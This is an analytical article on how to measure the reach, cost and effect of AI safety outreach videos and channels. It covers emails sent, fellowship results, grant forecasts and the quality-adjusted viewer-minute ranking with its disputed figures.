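There are far fewer traced results for other actions. Trazzi noted that Miles's career advice video linked to 80,000 Hours' advising service, and suggested that 80,000 Hours say whether its traffic had risen. He made the same suggestion about the AI 2027 video, which ends with a section on what to do and links to 80,000 Hours, BlueDot and ControlAI. None of the three seems to have published how many people followed those links. The nearest thing to a public result for Miles's audience is the report from MATS, the research fellowship, that his mention of it brought no massive influx of applications.

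Actions are hard to trace to AI in Context's videos partly because the team hadn't decided what to ask viewers to do. Messinger wrote in December 2025 that she wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned, "but we aren't sure what". For its third video, the team tried to make the next steps clearer and built a new landing page for people who want more context, skills or opportunities, according to 80,000 Hours' announcement. One reader thought the page should also suggest actions for people who won't work in AI safety, such as donating. The page makes tracing easier because its visitors probably came from the channel, but the announcement came too early to include results.

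80,000 Hours already traces slow outcomes for its job board. For its *Half-year update* (2026), it surveyed 91 organizations and learned of around 181 new placements attributable to the board. The update gives views for the MechaHitler video but no actions by viewers. 80,000 Hours could connect its videos to placements by asking job board users whether they had watched AI in Context before they started looking for work. It would still need to ask what else had influenced them.

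Protest groups can count both sign-ups and attendance, which may differ considerably. Trazzi claims that an interview with Yampolskiy led many people to join PauseAI, but gives no number. In June 2026, PauseAI UK reported that around 300 people had joined its march in London that February, half from PauseAI and half from Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms. A commenter noted that 227 people had signed up on PauseAI's page. Pull the Plug had its own sign-up page, so PauseAI's turnout was about 150 of those 227, or two-thirds. Comparing all 300 marchers with PauseAI's sign-ups alone makes turnout appear to exceed 100%.

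PauseAI UK expects to grow mainly because of progress in AI, so even a jump in sign-ups right after a video could be due to AI news. Its sign-up form could ask new members what prompted them to join that week, as well as where they first heard of the group.

A special purchase link or discount code would make it easier to trace book sales to a video. AI in Context's third video is about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and a rise in the book's sales after the video's release would be some evidence that it led viewers to buy the book. No public figures appear to connect the book's sales to that video or any other. Sales would also be an incomplete measure of success, because a viewer who has watched a long video about a book may feel less need to buy it.

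### Quick actions and slow ones

Abramovitch told critics of his ranking that donors really want to buy thought, career changes, protests and letters to the government. Trazzi replied that, if so, Siliconversations should have been at the very top of the ranking, which had left the channel out. Abramovitch defended continuing to count minutes by asking when anyone had last acted because of a clip of a minute or less. He thought longer videos, podcasts and above all books were more likely to lead people to act.

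Abramovitch is probably right that major decisions usually take more than a minute of video. But emailing a senator takes 17 seconds and little thought, so the two men are partly talking about different actions. A viewer may need many hours of explanation before changing careers, but only a clear request before sending an email.

Maxime Fournes of PauseAI drew a similar distinction between organizations. Fournes described ControlAI's work as "shallower" than PauseAI's, though not as an insult, citing efforts to get many people to sign a statement or subscribe to a newsletter. Fournes has a stake in the comparison, because PauseAI depends on volunteers who give far more of their time. Still, it is fair to say that 30,000 people who have used an email tool should not be counted as activists on that basis.

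Easy actions can still matter when enough people take them. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign, which lgonza and the co-author used as a comparison, got around 200,000 people to write to their members of Parliament about climate change. The campaign began in 2005, 412 members signed a motion supporting it, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. The campaign also had more than 100 allied organizations and a public that already accepted the problem, so the law can't be credited to the letters alone. ControlAI's 10,000 British emails are a much smaller effort, on a less familiar subject.

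The best argument for giving weight to quick actions is that their cause is clearer. Few people would have emailed a lawmaker about superintelligence that particular week without being asked, so the video probably caused most of the 2,000 emails. Someone who credits Miles with their career in AI safety may have had years of other influences. But a large benefit can matter more than a small one even when the evidence for it is weaker. If an explainer with 1.4 million views leads three people to spend 30 years each on AI safety, its action rate is about 0.0002%, and a count taken in the first week would include none of them. A funder could reasonably prefer those three careers to 2,000 emails that gain one or two parliamentary supporters.

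Action rates are therefore useful for comparing videos that make the same request, but ranking all videos together would require judging how many emails are worth one career change. Trazzi proposed multiplying a video's views by its action rate and by scores for quality, which leaves that judgment to whoever decides which actions to count. This formula would also reward creators for turning every explainer into an appeal, and viewers might stop responding if every channel did so.

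Quick actions such as sending an email may also lead to slower ones, such as taking a course, volunteering or changing jobs. ControlAI is well placed to check this, and could ask people a year after their first email whether they had done any of these. To test whether it can encourage such steps, it could invite a random half of first-time senders to an introductory course immediately and the rest six months later, then compare how many in each half had enrolled in any AI safety course before the second invitation went out.

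## What creators tell their funders

ControlAI can count emails because it runs the tool that sends them. Most video makers have no such figure, so they mainly report views, watch hours and followers to their funders. Their grant applications and updates also include forecasts, some of which outsiders can compare with results.

### What two videos cost 80,000 Hours

Messinger gave the most detailed account, publishing the costs of AI in Context's first two long videos in December 2025. She also estimated that an hour spent watching them was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 of an hour spent on the 80,000 Hours website.

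| | AI 2027 video | MechaHitler video |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | about $50,000 | about $64,000 |
| Total, including staff time | about $160,000 | about $174,000 |
| Cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost per equivalent website hour, at 1/3 (calculated) | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| Cost per equivalent website hour, at 1/300 (calculated) | $33 | $117 |

Messinger counted about 450 staff hours for each video, but for the MechaHitler video she assumed that figure instead of asking the staff again. Her totals imply a rate of about $240 per staff hour, which presumably covers overheads as well as pay. Her cost of $0.39 per watch hour doesn't quite match her other numbers, since $174,000 divided by 419,000 watch hours is $0.42. If her retention figure is right and the watch hours are wrong, the cost was about $0.28.

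The AI 2027 video was cheap per hour watched only because it got far more views than the team expected. At the 15,000 to 50,000 views they forecast, with the same average watch time, each hour watched would have cost $20 to $68. The team presumably had other reasons to go ahead, such as learning to make videos and the small chance of a hit.

### How much an hour of video is worth

Messinger gave three reasons why an hour of video might differ in value from an hour on the website. YouTube viewers are less likely to be the people 80,000 Hours wants to reach, and they probably engage less deeply. But she thought more of the effect on them was due to the video. She didn't explain how she turned these reasons into numbers.

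She wrote that even at 1/300, the cost was at the lower end of the range for programs that 80,000 Hours considers worthwhile. She gave no figures for those programs, so this is hard to check. In its review of 2023 to mid-2025, 80,000 Hours (2025) reported spending $10.38 million in 2024 and estimated that people spent 578,733 hours with its content, or about $18 an hour. The $33 for the AI 2027 video is nearly twice that, and the $117 for the MechaHitler video is more than six times as much. But the $10.38 million also paid for career advice and a job board, whose benefits come mostly from something other than time spent with content, so $18 is only a rough benchmark.

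80,000 Hours could narrow the range with its own records. In 2024, people spent 157,239 hours on its website, and its advising service received 9,444 applications, or one for every 17 website hours. If the AI 2027 video's 1.4 million watch hours had produced applications at a third of that rate, there would have been about 28,000, three times the 2024 total, and at 1/300 of the rate, about 280.

80,000 Hours would have noticed 28,000 applications, and it has reported nothing close to that number. An hour of video therefore probably leads to much less than a third as many applications as an hour on the website. The comparison is crude, because some applicants come through the podcast or friends and some viewers may apply years later. Adding a question about AI in Context to the application form would improve it with almost no effort.

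### Waiting for an end metric

According to the review, the video program aimed to cause career changes, raise the status of relevant ideas and motivate people to act, but 80,000 Hours had not yet decided which metrics to prioritize for it. In January 2026, Messinger still had no priority metrics. She called the choice of metrics the team's biggest open question and hoped to share an answer within a quarter or two.

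In its March 2026 update, 80,000 Hours reported that its video team had doubled to four staff, but gave no measure of the videos' impact. The team's post about its third long video, *New Video*, didn't give one either, and 80,000 Hours does not appear to have announced any such measure since.

80,000 Hours's experience with paid marketing shows how much such a measure can matter. Over two and a half years, it spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships, and the results met or exceeded its expectations on average. But an internal analysis in 2025 suggested that the advertisements weren't attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted, so it cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and shifted its focus to unpaid content, beginning with video. It knew much less about the viewers of its videos than about the users it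 gained through sponsorships.

The AI in Context team measures clicks far more closely than effects on viewers. According to *How AI in Context approaches thumbnails*, the team makes dozens of thumbnails for each video, runs each test for about six hours and has someone checking the results almost continuously for the first few days. It has also published the full thumbnail data for its third video. Focusing on clicks is sensible because YouTube supplies the data within hours and the team can act on it immediately. A survey of viewers would take weeks and might not change anything until the next video.

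### Forecasts on Manifund

Manifund publishes funding applications and lets donors question the applicants in public. Three of its pages contain forecasts for video projects. Trazzi used the site to raise money for his TikTok clips, and CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, used it to seek funding for advising established YouTubers. The third page, Shapira's for Doom Debates, has updates going back to 2024.

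| Project | Forecast or target | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Trazzi's clips | 6.5 million to 10 million views in 20 weeks, and 15,000 followers | 5 million views in four weeks and 18,000 followers; no final total |
| CeSIA's advice to creators | 2 million views as the median | None posted |
| Doom Debates | 10,000 subscribers by the end of 2024 | Growth in views and watch hours; no subscriber count in the updates |

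Trazzi's clips averaged 1.25 million views a week in the first four weeks, 2.5 times the rate in his best-case forecast. He needed only 1.5 million more views in the remaining 16 weeks to meet his base-case forecast, so he very probably did. If he drew the $2,000 a week he had asked for, those first four weeks cost $1.60 per thousand views. He had told donors to expect about $4 in the best case, compared with $5 to $15 for TikTok advertisements. His base case works out at about $6, which is within the range he gave for advertisements.

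Trazzi's target counted views of every clip, including some that had little to do with AI safety. In one with 600,000 views, Sam Altman said that ChatGPT logs would not stay private in a lawsuit. Trazzi thought clips like this would draw people in and lead them to clips about risk. He left out calls to action because he believed they reduced the reach of TikTok clips. He reported that about 0.5% of viewers clicked on his profile, and that these roughly 5,000 clicks led to 4,000 views of the videos pinned there. Later figures on those clicks would have tested his plan better than another total of views.

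CeSIA asked for up to $36,000 to employ someone for six months. It had already spent about 20 hours checking facts and improving arguments for a video by the French YouTuber Ego that got more than 4 million views, and 10 hours on another creator's video that got 25,000. Its median forecast was 2 million views, with a 25% chance of more than 4 million, a 10% chance of more than 10 million and a 1% chance of more than 50 million.

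This forecast is better than a single number because it shows how uncertain CeSIA was. But one result could hardly prove it wrong, since 300,000 views and 12 million would both fit it. To check forecasts like this, a funder would have to collect them from many projects and see whether about half the projects beat their median forecasts. CeSIA also estimated a cost of about $0.01 per view, which relies on an average of 3 million to 4 million views. The 10% chance of a very big hit contributes at least 1.4 million of that average. At the median, the cost would be $0.018 per view.

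It is also uncertain how many of those views CeSIA could take credit for. If Ego would have made a video about AI anyway, CeSIA's contribution was to make it more accurate and, by its own account, less paralyzing. The better measure would then be how much CeSIA's advice improved the script. CeSIA expected about one video in six to fall below its quality standards, and it promised to report which creators, messages and formats worked best. Its Manifund page has neither that report nor any viewing figures, and it is unclear from the page whether the project went ahead.

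The Doom Debates page covers the longest period. In the summer of 2024, two months after launch, the channel had 640 subscribers and 5,800 watch hours. Shapira later reported that views per episode had risen from 1,000 to 5,000 in six months, and then that the show was getting 40,000 views a month. By September 2026, he was reporting more than 20,000 watch hours a month, about seven times the 2024 rate. The channel grew, but he kept changing the measure and never reported whether he had met his subscriber target.

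Shapira said in advance what would count as failure, which few creators do. He wrote that the project would not have gone as he hoped if the audience grew by less than 50% in a year while the channel was still below 250,000 subscribers. He was answering Trazzi, who was deciding whether to donate and also asked what viewers were supposed to do after watching. Shapira promised to survey viewers and count how many joined PauseAI's online group, but his later updates include neither the survey results nor the count.

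### Training new creators

Chen and Akshyae Singh founded the Frame Fellowship, the eight-week program that Oganah attended. Mox, the San Francisco workspace, originally proposed it as three months of training for 20 people, arguing that each dollar spent on AI safety video bought about 120 minutes of viewing. *The Frame Fellowship* later invited applications for a smaller program of eight weeks for 10 people.

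Eleven fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, took part between January and March 2026. Singh (2026) reports in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety* that they made over 260 pieces of content with an estimated 7 million views. That is about 27,000 views per piece, although a few hits may account for most of the total. Singh didn't report how many of the views went to the 60% of the fellows' output that had to be about AI.

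Singh gave neither the program's cost nor its watch time, so readers can't compare it with the 120 minutes per dollar in the original pitch. If the average view lasted one minute, the program would have had to cost less than about $58,000, or $5,300 per fellow, to match that rate. It probably cost more, since it offered flights, housing, meals and a stipend. But a fair assessment of the training would also count the videos the fellows make in later years.

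Singh reported that many fellows' audiences grew by 2 to 12 times. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, because the program chose the most promising applicants and gave them eight weeks to work on their channels. For a fairer test, the organizers could pick the last few fellows at random from a shortlist and compare their audiences a year later with those of the shortlisted applicants who weren't picked.

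About 60% of the fellows later received funding or contracts from groups such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, BlueDot and Seismic. This is a better sign than the view count because those organizations were risking their own money, though it would be less informative if they relied on the same view counts. Singh's other examples are harder to compare. One fellow's average views per video rose from 20,000 to 200,000. Another's videos on "AI psychosis" led three universities to contact her, and Trazzi, also a fellow, organized a protest of more than 200 people outside three AI companies.

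Singh's main lesson was to "optimize for inputs, not outcomes", meaning more videos, more experiments and faster feedback. That makes sense for an eight-week program, which is too short to produce many career changes. But Singh's claim that outcomes follow from inputs is still an assumption. A second cohort was due to finish on 15 November 2026, according to *Meet the Fellows*. Following up with both cohorts could test the claim.

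Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us* describes a bootcamp for influencers whose organizers worked hard to convince participants that they didn't have to post about AI at all. They thought creators needed this freedom to make authentic content. They may be right, but this makes success even harder to judge by output, because a funder who counted AI videos would have to treat a participant who chose not to make any as a failure.

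### What the Future of Life Institute reports

The Future of Life Institute's head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the institute had funded 30 creator projects by April 2026. According to its application form, it planned to spend $100,000 a month, enough for seven videos a year as expensive as the one about AI 2027.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* page describes the kinds of content the institute wants. Since September 2026, its priorities have included incidents involving advanced AI and ways that people could lose control of it. The page doesn't list the projects the institute has funded or their results, but successful applicants must disclose the institute's support to their audiences. An outsider could therefore search for these disclosures to compile a partial list of projects, including ones that got few views.

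The institute publishes a little more about some of its other grants. The entry for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Narrative Project* (2026) lists the amount ($250,000), the lead investigator and three collaborating groups. It describes the purpose in one sentence, as democratizing discussion of AI and engaging storytellers to cover AI safety in mass media. It gives no target against which a reader could later judge the project's success, though the institute may well have set targets privately.

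### Eight watch parties in Berkeley

An economics student at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed a project on Manifund that would have tried to measure what viewers understood. The student wanted to test the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM), the unit used in Abramovitch and Chen's ranking, and hoped to base its quality scores on data from viewers.

The plan was to hold eight 90-minute watch parties with 10 paid participants each and record what they understood and whether they wanted to learn more. Three trained raters would score transcripts and comments from about 50 videos for accuracy and depth of reflection, and four experts would review the scoring rules. The student would then look for connections between these results and figures from YouTube, such as the share of people who click on a video. The budget was $14,800, including $11,000 for the watch parties.

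The page shows no findings or progress updates, and it is unclear whether anyone funded the study. That is a pity, because the study would have cost less than a tenth as much as the AI 2027 video and included direct questions about what people had learned.

The design had serious weaknesses, although the student described the main risks as "logistical rather than conceptual". Eighty people willing to attend a watch party in Berkeley are very unlike a YouTube audience. People who watch together also influence each other, so the study would have had closer to eight independent results than 80. Eight sessions would leave time for perhaps two dozen videos at most, too few to establish how YouTube's figures relate to understanding across all 50 videos.

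The study would have been more informative if the student had randomly chosen half of the participants to answer questions about AI risk before the video and asked the other half the same questions afterwards. The difference between the groups' answers would have given a rough estimate of what people learned, without anyone answering the same questions twice.

### Why failures are hard to find

Creators usually decide what to report, and they prefer figures that make their work look good, such as watch time for a channel with a few devoted viewers or views for one with a popular clip. The public record can therefore become too favorable without anyone lying. 80,000 Hours admitted in its review that keeping the document short had made it more positive, partly because challenges are harder to write about clearly.

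Creators also have less reason to write about projects that go badly. If the AI 2027 video had received 15,000 views, Messinger might still have published a retrospective, but fewer people would have asked for one. Trazzi posted two updates in his first month, when his results were excellent, and then none for the rest of the grant. He may have been busy making clips, and the later results may have been just as good. Readers can't tell, so a missing report shouldn't count as evidence of success or failure.

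The choice of measure can matter even more when funders pay creators by results. *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* (Singh, 2025) proposed paying small creators $100 for a video with 5,000 to 50,000 views after a week, $200 for up to 100,000 and $400 for more. A creator with 48,000 views on the sixth day could have doubled the fee by getting another 2,000. Singh planned to check videos for accuracy before publication, but a creator would have earned nothing extra for explaining the subject well. Singh sought up to $55,000 and forecast more than 10 million views by early 2026, but the program had raised nothing six days before its deadline.

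Funders also have reasons not to publish negative assessments, which could embarrass a creator and draw attention to the funder's own mistake. Criticism can also be awkward in such a small field. Chen, for example, co-founded both Manifund and the Frame Fellowship and co-wrote the best-known ranking of channels. When Abramovitch questioned the cost of Trazzi's clips, he apologized more than once for singling Trazzi out. His criticism was useful to other donors because it led Trazzi to explain that he spent five to six hours a day looking for clips and another two to three editing and uploading them.

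Funders could get better reports without publishing their private assessments. They could ask each applicant to name one main measure in advance, then withhold a small part of the grant until the creator reports the result, whatever it is. Under this rule, Shapira would have reported his subscriber count at the end of 2024, and Trazzi would have posted his total for the year.

### Views as an early test of skill

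There is still a good case for paying attention to views early in a project, because a video can't change anyone's mind if nobody watches it, and most new channels never find an audience. Spartz told donors on Manifund that it normally takes years to gain any traction on YouTube, and that Trazzi's results put him in roughly the top 2% of channels. Abramovitch disagreed that the work needed rare skill, and thought students or people in cheaper countries could achieve four to five times as much for the same money. Trazzi replied that a donor would then have to pay for months of trial and error, which might fail.

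Nanda wasn't confident that the clips were a good idea, but he donated enough for another month because he thought it would be valuable to learn more. Using early views to decide whether to continue is sensible for a small grant. If the clips had found no audience, donors could have stopped after spending a few thousand dollars.

Views are a weaker test of whether someone can explain AI risk. Altman's remarks on privacy may have spread because people worry about their own chats, and a talent for finding such clips might not help someone make a video on why advanced AI could be hard to control. One hit may also be mostly luck, so several videos on the intended subject are a better test than a channel's highest view count. AI in Context passed that test when its second long video also reached more than a million people's screens. A funder would now learn more from surveying a few hundred of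 its viewers than from another million views.

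## Cost per engaged viewer across channels

A funder choosing between channels also needs to know how much attention each one gets for its money. Abramovitch and Chen tried to estimate this in September 2025. They followed the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that publishes cost-effectiveness estimates for global health programs and the spreadsheets behind them. Introducing the ranking, Chen said that AI safety videos were among the most popular projects on Manifund and that he wanted better estimates of their impact.

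### The formula

The ranking's unit is the quality-adjusted viewer-minute (QAVM):

QAVM = views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

The first three terms give ordinary viewer-minutes. The other three are scores that Abramovitch chose after watching a lot of the videos and talking to Chen and others. Dividing the result by a channel's costs gives its QAVM per dollar.

| Score | Meaning of a score of 1 | Range |
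|---|---|---|
| Audience (Qa) | Viewers matter as much as people picked at random from the whole world | Usually 0.1 to 100, mostly 1 to 10 |
| Fidelity (Qf) | A minute is worth as much as a minute of an average Robert Miles video | Usually 0.01 to 10 |
| Alignment (Qm) | The message is the one the judge most wants to spread | −1 to 1 |

The audience score can vary the most. Abramovitch's extreme examples were a score of zero for someone about to die alone and perhaps a billion for an audience made up only of the US president. He and Chen considered using income as a guide, which would give the average American a score of about 7, but they cared more about reaching a poor computer science student at MIT than about reaching a real estate developer in Miami. Every channel got at least 2, and Miles got 12.

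Fidelity covers both how well a video gets its point across and how important the point is. Someone who would trade four minutes of a video for one minute of Miles's videos should give that video a fidelity score of 0.25. No channel except Miles's seems to have scored above 0.5.

A video's alignment score depends on the judge's goals. A judge who most wants viewers to take up AI safety careers, and values a call to pause AI half as much, would give a video calling for a pause a score of 0.5. A video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible could get −1, so its total score would fall as more people watched.

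Suppose a 20-minute video costs $20,000 and gets 100,000 views, and the average view lasts a third of its length. That is about 670,000 viewer-minutes. Multiplying by scores of 6, 0.5 and 0.8 gives 1.6 million QAVM, or 80 QAVM per dollar. Abramovitch called alignment perhaps the most subjective score and invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own scores.

### Estimated minutes, unpaid time and sponsors

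Spartz, Floyd and Labenz gave Abramovitch viewing data for Species, AI in Context and Cognitive Revolution. For Miles, Rational Animations and the Future of Life Institute, he assumed 33% retention, based on conversations with creators. The ranking therefore mixes measured and estimated minutes. Trazzi objected that it didn't make clear which were which, and Abramovitch agreed to make this clearer.

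The costs include unpaid time. Abramovitch asked creators who weren't drawing a salary to estimate what they could earn elsewhere, because a channel could otherwise look efficient by not paying its makers for a while. Spartz had spent $100,000 on videos for his channel, Species, and counting a year of his time added another $100,000, which halved its score. AI in Context would have scored about two and a half times as high if staff time had been excluded.

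Abramovitch subtracted advertising and sponsorship income from a channel's costs. He reasoned that a channel earns this money because people want to watch it, and that the best channels should eventually pay for themselves. But the subtraction can produce strange results. For Cognitive Revolution, he added $250,000 in production costs to two years of Labenz's time at $250,000 a year, then subtracted $500,000 in revenue, for a net cost of $250,000. If he had valued Labenz's time at $100,000 a year, as he did Spartz's, revenue would have exceeded costs and the channel would have had no meaningful score.

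Abramovitch admitted that the podcast "somewhat breaks" his formulas. The ranking also counts only YouTube minutes, though the sponsors are presumably paying for the audio audience too. Labenz told Abramovitch that the audio version gets more engagement than the YouTube one.

### The results and the benchmarks

Dickens recalculated the ranking by views per dollar in a comment under Abramovitch and Chen's post. He also published an average of views per dollar and viewer-minutes per dollar, which readers can use to estimate viewer-minutes per dollar. The figures in this table exclude the quality scores.

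| Channel | Views per dollar | Viewer-minutes per dollar (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| AI in Context | 36 | 350 |
| Species | 35 | 340 |
| Cognitive Revolution | 23 | 240 |
| Future of Life Institute | 35 | 170 |
| The AI Risk Network | 8 | 140 |
| The Inside View (YouTube) | 7 | 60 |
| Robert Miles | 7 | 32 |
| Rational Animations | 5 | 29 |
| Doom Debates | 1 | 19 |
| Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 18 |

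Several of these figures turned out to be wrong. Abramovitch and Chen concluded that the best value came from well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes, rather than long podcasts or short clips, and from creators who earn money from their videos. But Cognitive Revolution, which they named as one of the best, is a long podcast, and the AI 2027 video lasts more than half an hour. When a reader questioned the conclusion about length, Abramovitch said he meant it only as a very weak claim because there were so few channels.

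They also wrote that good channels produce 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar, "or about 2.5-5 hours". But a QAVM equals one minute of actual viewing only if the three scores multiply to 1.

For comparison, they estimated what the same money would buy without a channel:

- Promoting an existing video on YouTube costs about $0.03 for a view of 15 seconds, which gives about 8 viewer-minutes per dollar.
- Paying people the world's average income, about $6 an hour, to watch videos would give 10.
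- A 30-second advertisement during the 2025 Super Bowl cost about $8 million and reached 120 million Americans, which also gives about 8.

None of these benchmark figures include production costs, yet even the lowest channels in the table did about twice as well with those costs included. The benchmarks are fairly easy to beat, though their ranking depends on the audience scores. Abramovitch and Chen gave the Super Bowl audience a score of about 3, which works out to 24 QAVM per dollar. The income comparison that Abramovitch later used in the comments would give Americans a score of 7, which would raise the result to more than 50 QAVM per dollar.

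Paying people to watch would also cost more in the places where most funders want viewers. The student on Manifund proposed $40 an hour for watch parties in Berkeley, a rate at which a dollar buys a minute and a half of viewing.

### Robert Miles's score

Miles's $300,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund covered only three of the roughly ten years he had been making videos, so Abramovitch assumed a cost of $100,000 a year, or $1 million in total. Dividing the script's estimate of 31.6 million viewer-minutes by that cost gave a first score of about 32 viewer-minutes per dollar.

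Miles then corrected both numbers. He said he had paid for his early work himself and first asked for money in about 2018, when he got about $40,000 for a year. He had an AI research tool add up his grants, which also gave about $300,000. His dashboard showed 46.4 million minutes, which implies that his average view lasted about 48% of the video instead of 33%. Adding his appearances on Computerphile brought the total to 143.7 million minutes.

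| Viewing counted | Cost | Viewer-minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Script's estimate for his channel, 31.6 million minutes | $1 million | 32 |
| Dashboard total for his channel, 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 |
| Channel and Computerphile, 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 |
| Channel and Computerphile, 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 |

The score rose fifteenfold, although no one's opinion of the videos' quality had changed. Excluding the Computerphile videos from before he had funding lowers the total to 121.2 million minutes and the score to about 400.

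Chen replied that the $1 million was probably meant to include the income Miles gave up while funding himself. This is a good objection to the two scores based on $300,000, because Abramovitch had counted a year of Spartz's time as a cost. Counting Miles's lost income too gives a score of 144 per dollar, shown in the last row of the table. If Miles spent only half of his working time on videos, the cost would be $500,000 and the score about 290. We can't work out the cost from the grants, because some of that money paid for other work.

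Neither cost figure includes Computerphile's production costs or the cost of building the audience that Miles reached through the channel. His appearances were a very good use of his time, but a funder couldn't expect to buy 97 million more minutes of viewing at the same price.

### Trazzi's clips

Trazzi had a similar dispute over his TikTok clips. Their published score was 18 per dollar, based on a cost of $24,000. That score and Dickens's figure of 217 views per dollar imply that the average view lasted five seconds. Abramovitch had asked Trazzi for his viewer-minutes but received only a view count, and so estimated them using an assumed clip length and share watched. Trazzi said that he had been away from his laptop, that TikTok gave him no easy way to get the total, and that Abramovitch hadn't made clear how much the number mattered.

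Trazzi first put the score at 389, using his actual watch time and the $8,000 he had earned in four weeks of his grant. Abramovitch objected that Trazzi had been posting since 15 June. At the $2,000 a week Trazzi had asked for, 13 weeks of work came to $26,000, even if the first nine were unpaid. Trazzi accepted that cost for the sake of argument and reported 4.15 million minutes for the whole period, or 160 minutes per dollar.

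The figure of 160 viewer-minutes is the best of the three because its minutes and costs cover the same 13 weeks. But Abramovitch and Trazzi still disagreed about the clips' quality. Abramovitch had given them an overall score of 0.1, which would turn 160 viewer-minutes into 16 QAVM. Trazzi first gave them 2.0, then lowered this to 1.0 by halving the fidelity score, so that no clip would count for more than an average minute of Cognitive Revolution. Nanda had questioned the higher score.

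They disagreed even more about The Inside View, Trazzi's YouTube channel, which Abramovitch scored at 0.2 and Trazzi at 2.7. Trazzi's best argument was that Cognitive Revolution scored 12 times as high as his channel, although Labenz had reposted one of Trazzi's interviews there. Audience can explain at most a factor of three, because Cognitive Revolution had an audience score of 6 and no channel had less than 2. The remaining factor of at least four must come from fidelity and alignment, which should be the same for the same interview. One shared interview doesn't show that the two channels deserve equal scores, but Nanda agreed that 0.2 seemed unreasonable.

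### The other disputed channels

For the Future of Life Institute's score, Abramovitch counted the views of the institute's whole channel, but Trazzi guessed that the $500,000 cost was for five years of the podcast alone. He asked whether the money also covered the institute's more popular films. Abramovitch answered that he had relied on estimates more for this entry than for any other, and that the institute hadn't yet replied to him.

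If the $500,000 does cover only the podcast, its score would be much lower. Suppose the average episode lasts 90 minutes and viewers watch 12% of it on average, as they do with Trazzi's own most viewed podcasts. The podcast's 1 million views would then add up to about 11 million viewer-minutes, or 22 per dollar instead of 170.

For Rational Animations, by contrast, better data made the result worse. Abramovitch first estimated from public grants that it had received about $3.5 million in funding, but the team then told him the figure was $4,395,132. Trazzi was surprised to see a channel with such high production values in eighth place, and attributed this to its audience score of 4, a third of Miles's. Abramovitch replied that it was also eighth on plain viewer-minutes, because it had spent more than all the other channels combined.

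Abramovitch is right that the audience score can't explain Rational Animations' low rank. Even if its true retention were 48%, as on Miles's channel, it would get only about 42 viewer-minutes per dollar. A donor who cared only about AI safety would also have to exclude both the viewer-minutes and the costs of its videos on other subjects.

Shapira objected that a new channel has to invest before it has an audience, so comparing its first year with another channel's first ten will favor the older one. He wrote that Nvidia would have looked like a poor investment after one year by this method. He wanted the score for Doom Debates to include the chance that the show would keep growing and become influential. Abramovitch said many creators had asked for something similar, and he refused because each would make a case for their own growth. He preferred to fund small attempts and expand the ones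 that worked.

Both positions are reasonable, because Abramovitch was measuring what past money had bought, while an investor in a young channel wants to know what future money will buy. Doom Debates did grow, and in September 2026 Shapira reported 20,000 watch hours a month, or 1.2 million viewer-minutes. If the show cost $10,000 a month to make, that would be 120 viewer-minutes per dollar, about six times its earlier score. Dickens suggested fitting a growth curve to every channel's views, which would at least apply the same rule to all of them.

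### Whether the hundredth minute is worth as much as the first

Ranking the channels by views per dollar instead of minutes per dollar moves Trazzi's clips from last place to first, with six times as many views per dollar as AI in Context. Dickens thought views were closer to the right measure, because the first minute a person watches probably matters far more than the hundredth. He suggested using the logarithm of the time watched, so that each doubling of that time adds the same value.

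Another reader would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour. Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but said he would take 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour over the 100 million. He therefore valued an hour about 17 to 20 times as much as two minutes, though it is 30 times as long. At that rate, doubling the time someone watches raises its value by roughly 80%, compared with 100% if every minute counted equally. He considered this close enough to proportional to keep the formula simple.

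The same reasoning applies to whether the clips were more cost-effective than the AI 2027 video. With Trazzi's corrected figures, the clips got about 200 views per dollar at 48 seconds each, while AI in Context, which made the AI 2027 video, got 36 at nearly ten minutes each. Assuming equal audiences and equally good minutes, the two would be equally cost-effective if doubling the watch time raised a view's value by about 60%. The AI 2027 video therefore comes out ahead using Abramovitch's figure of 80%, but the clips do if value grows with the logarithm of watch time, as Dickens suggests.

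Nobody has measured this figure. It may also vary within a video, because a viewer who leaves during the introduction has learned almost nothing and the argument may not be complete until the tenth minute, in which case the value of a minute would rise before it fell. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning people to watch two, ten or thirty minutes of the same explainer and asking them a month later what they believe.

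Messinger added that creators can't freely swap long videos for short ones. She thought a five-minute video might do badly on YouTube, and that shorter videos don't take proportionally less work. Even if a donor valued early minutes more, AI in Context couldn't necessarily turn one 45-minute video into nine good short ones.

Short clips may have an advantage if they reach people whom long videos miss. In *Why I'm posting AI safety related clips on TikTok*, Trazzi argued that most outreach targeted viewers of long YouTube videos and neglected younger people who get their information from TikTok. His audience data don't support the point about age, since 61% of his TikTok viewers were over 35. They may still have been new to the subject, which would be a better reason than age to value the first minute they watched.

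### Counting actions instead

Trazzi's alternative formula multiplies views by the action rate and the three quality scores. Since the action rate is actions divided by views, the views cancel out, leaving the number of traced actions weighted by quality. A creator with 2,000 emails would get the same credit whether the emails came from 80,000 views or 8 million.

That makes sense for a donor who is paying for emails, but any video without a traceable request, including Trazzi's own clips, would score zero. He also proposed two more scores, one for how neglected a type of video is and one for how original the video is. He argued, for example, that someone who had watched five videos about AI 2027 would learn more from *Writing Doom* than from the average one of those five. He may be right, but reasonable judges can disagree about each extra score.

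### Newspaper articles, a film and Kurzgesagt

In the same discussion, Otto estimated that the Existential Risk Observatory's work with the traditional press had produced 254 minutes of reading per dollar, not adjusted for quality. This would put it between Species and Cognitive Revolution. He assumed that people spend 57 seconds on a short article and 123 seconds on a long one, and estimated readership mostly from the circulation of the newspapers and magazines.

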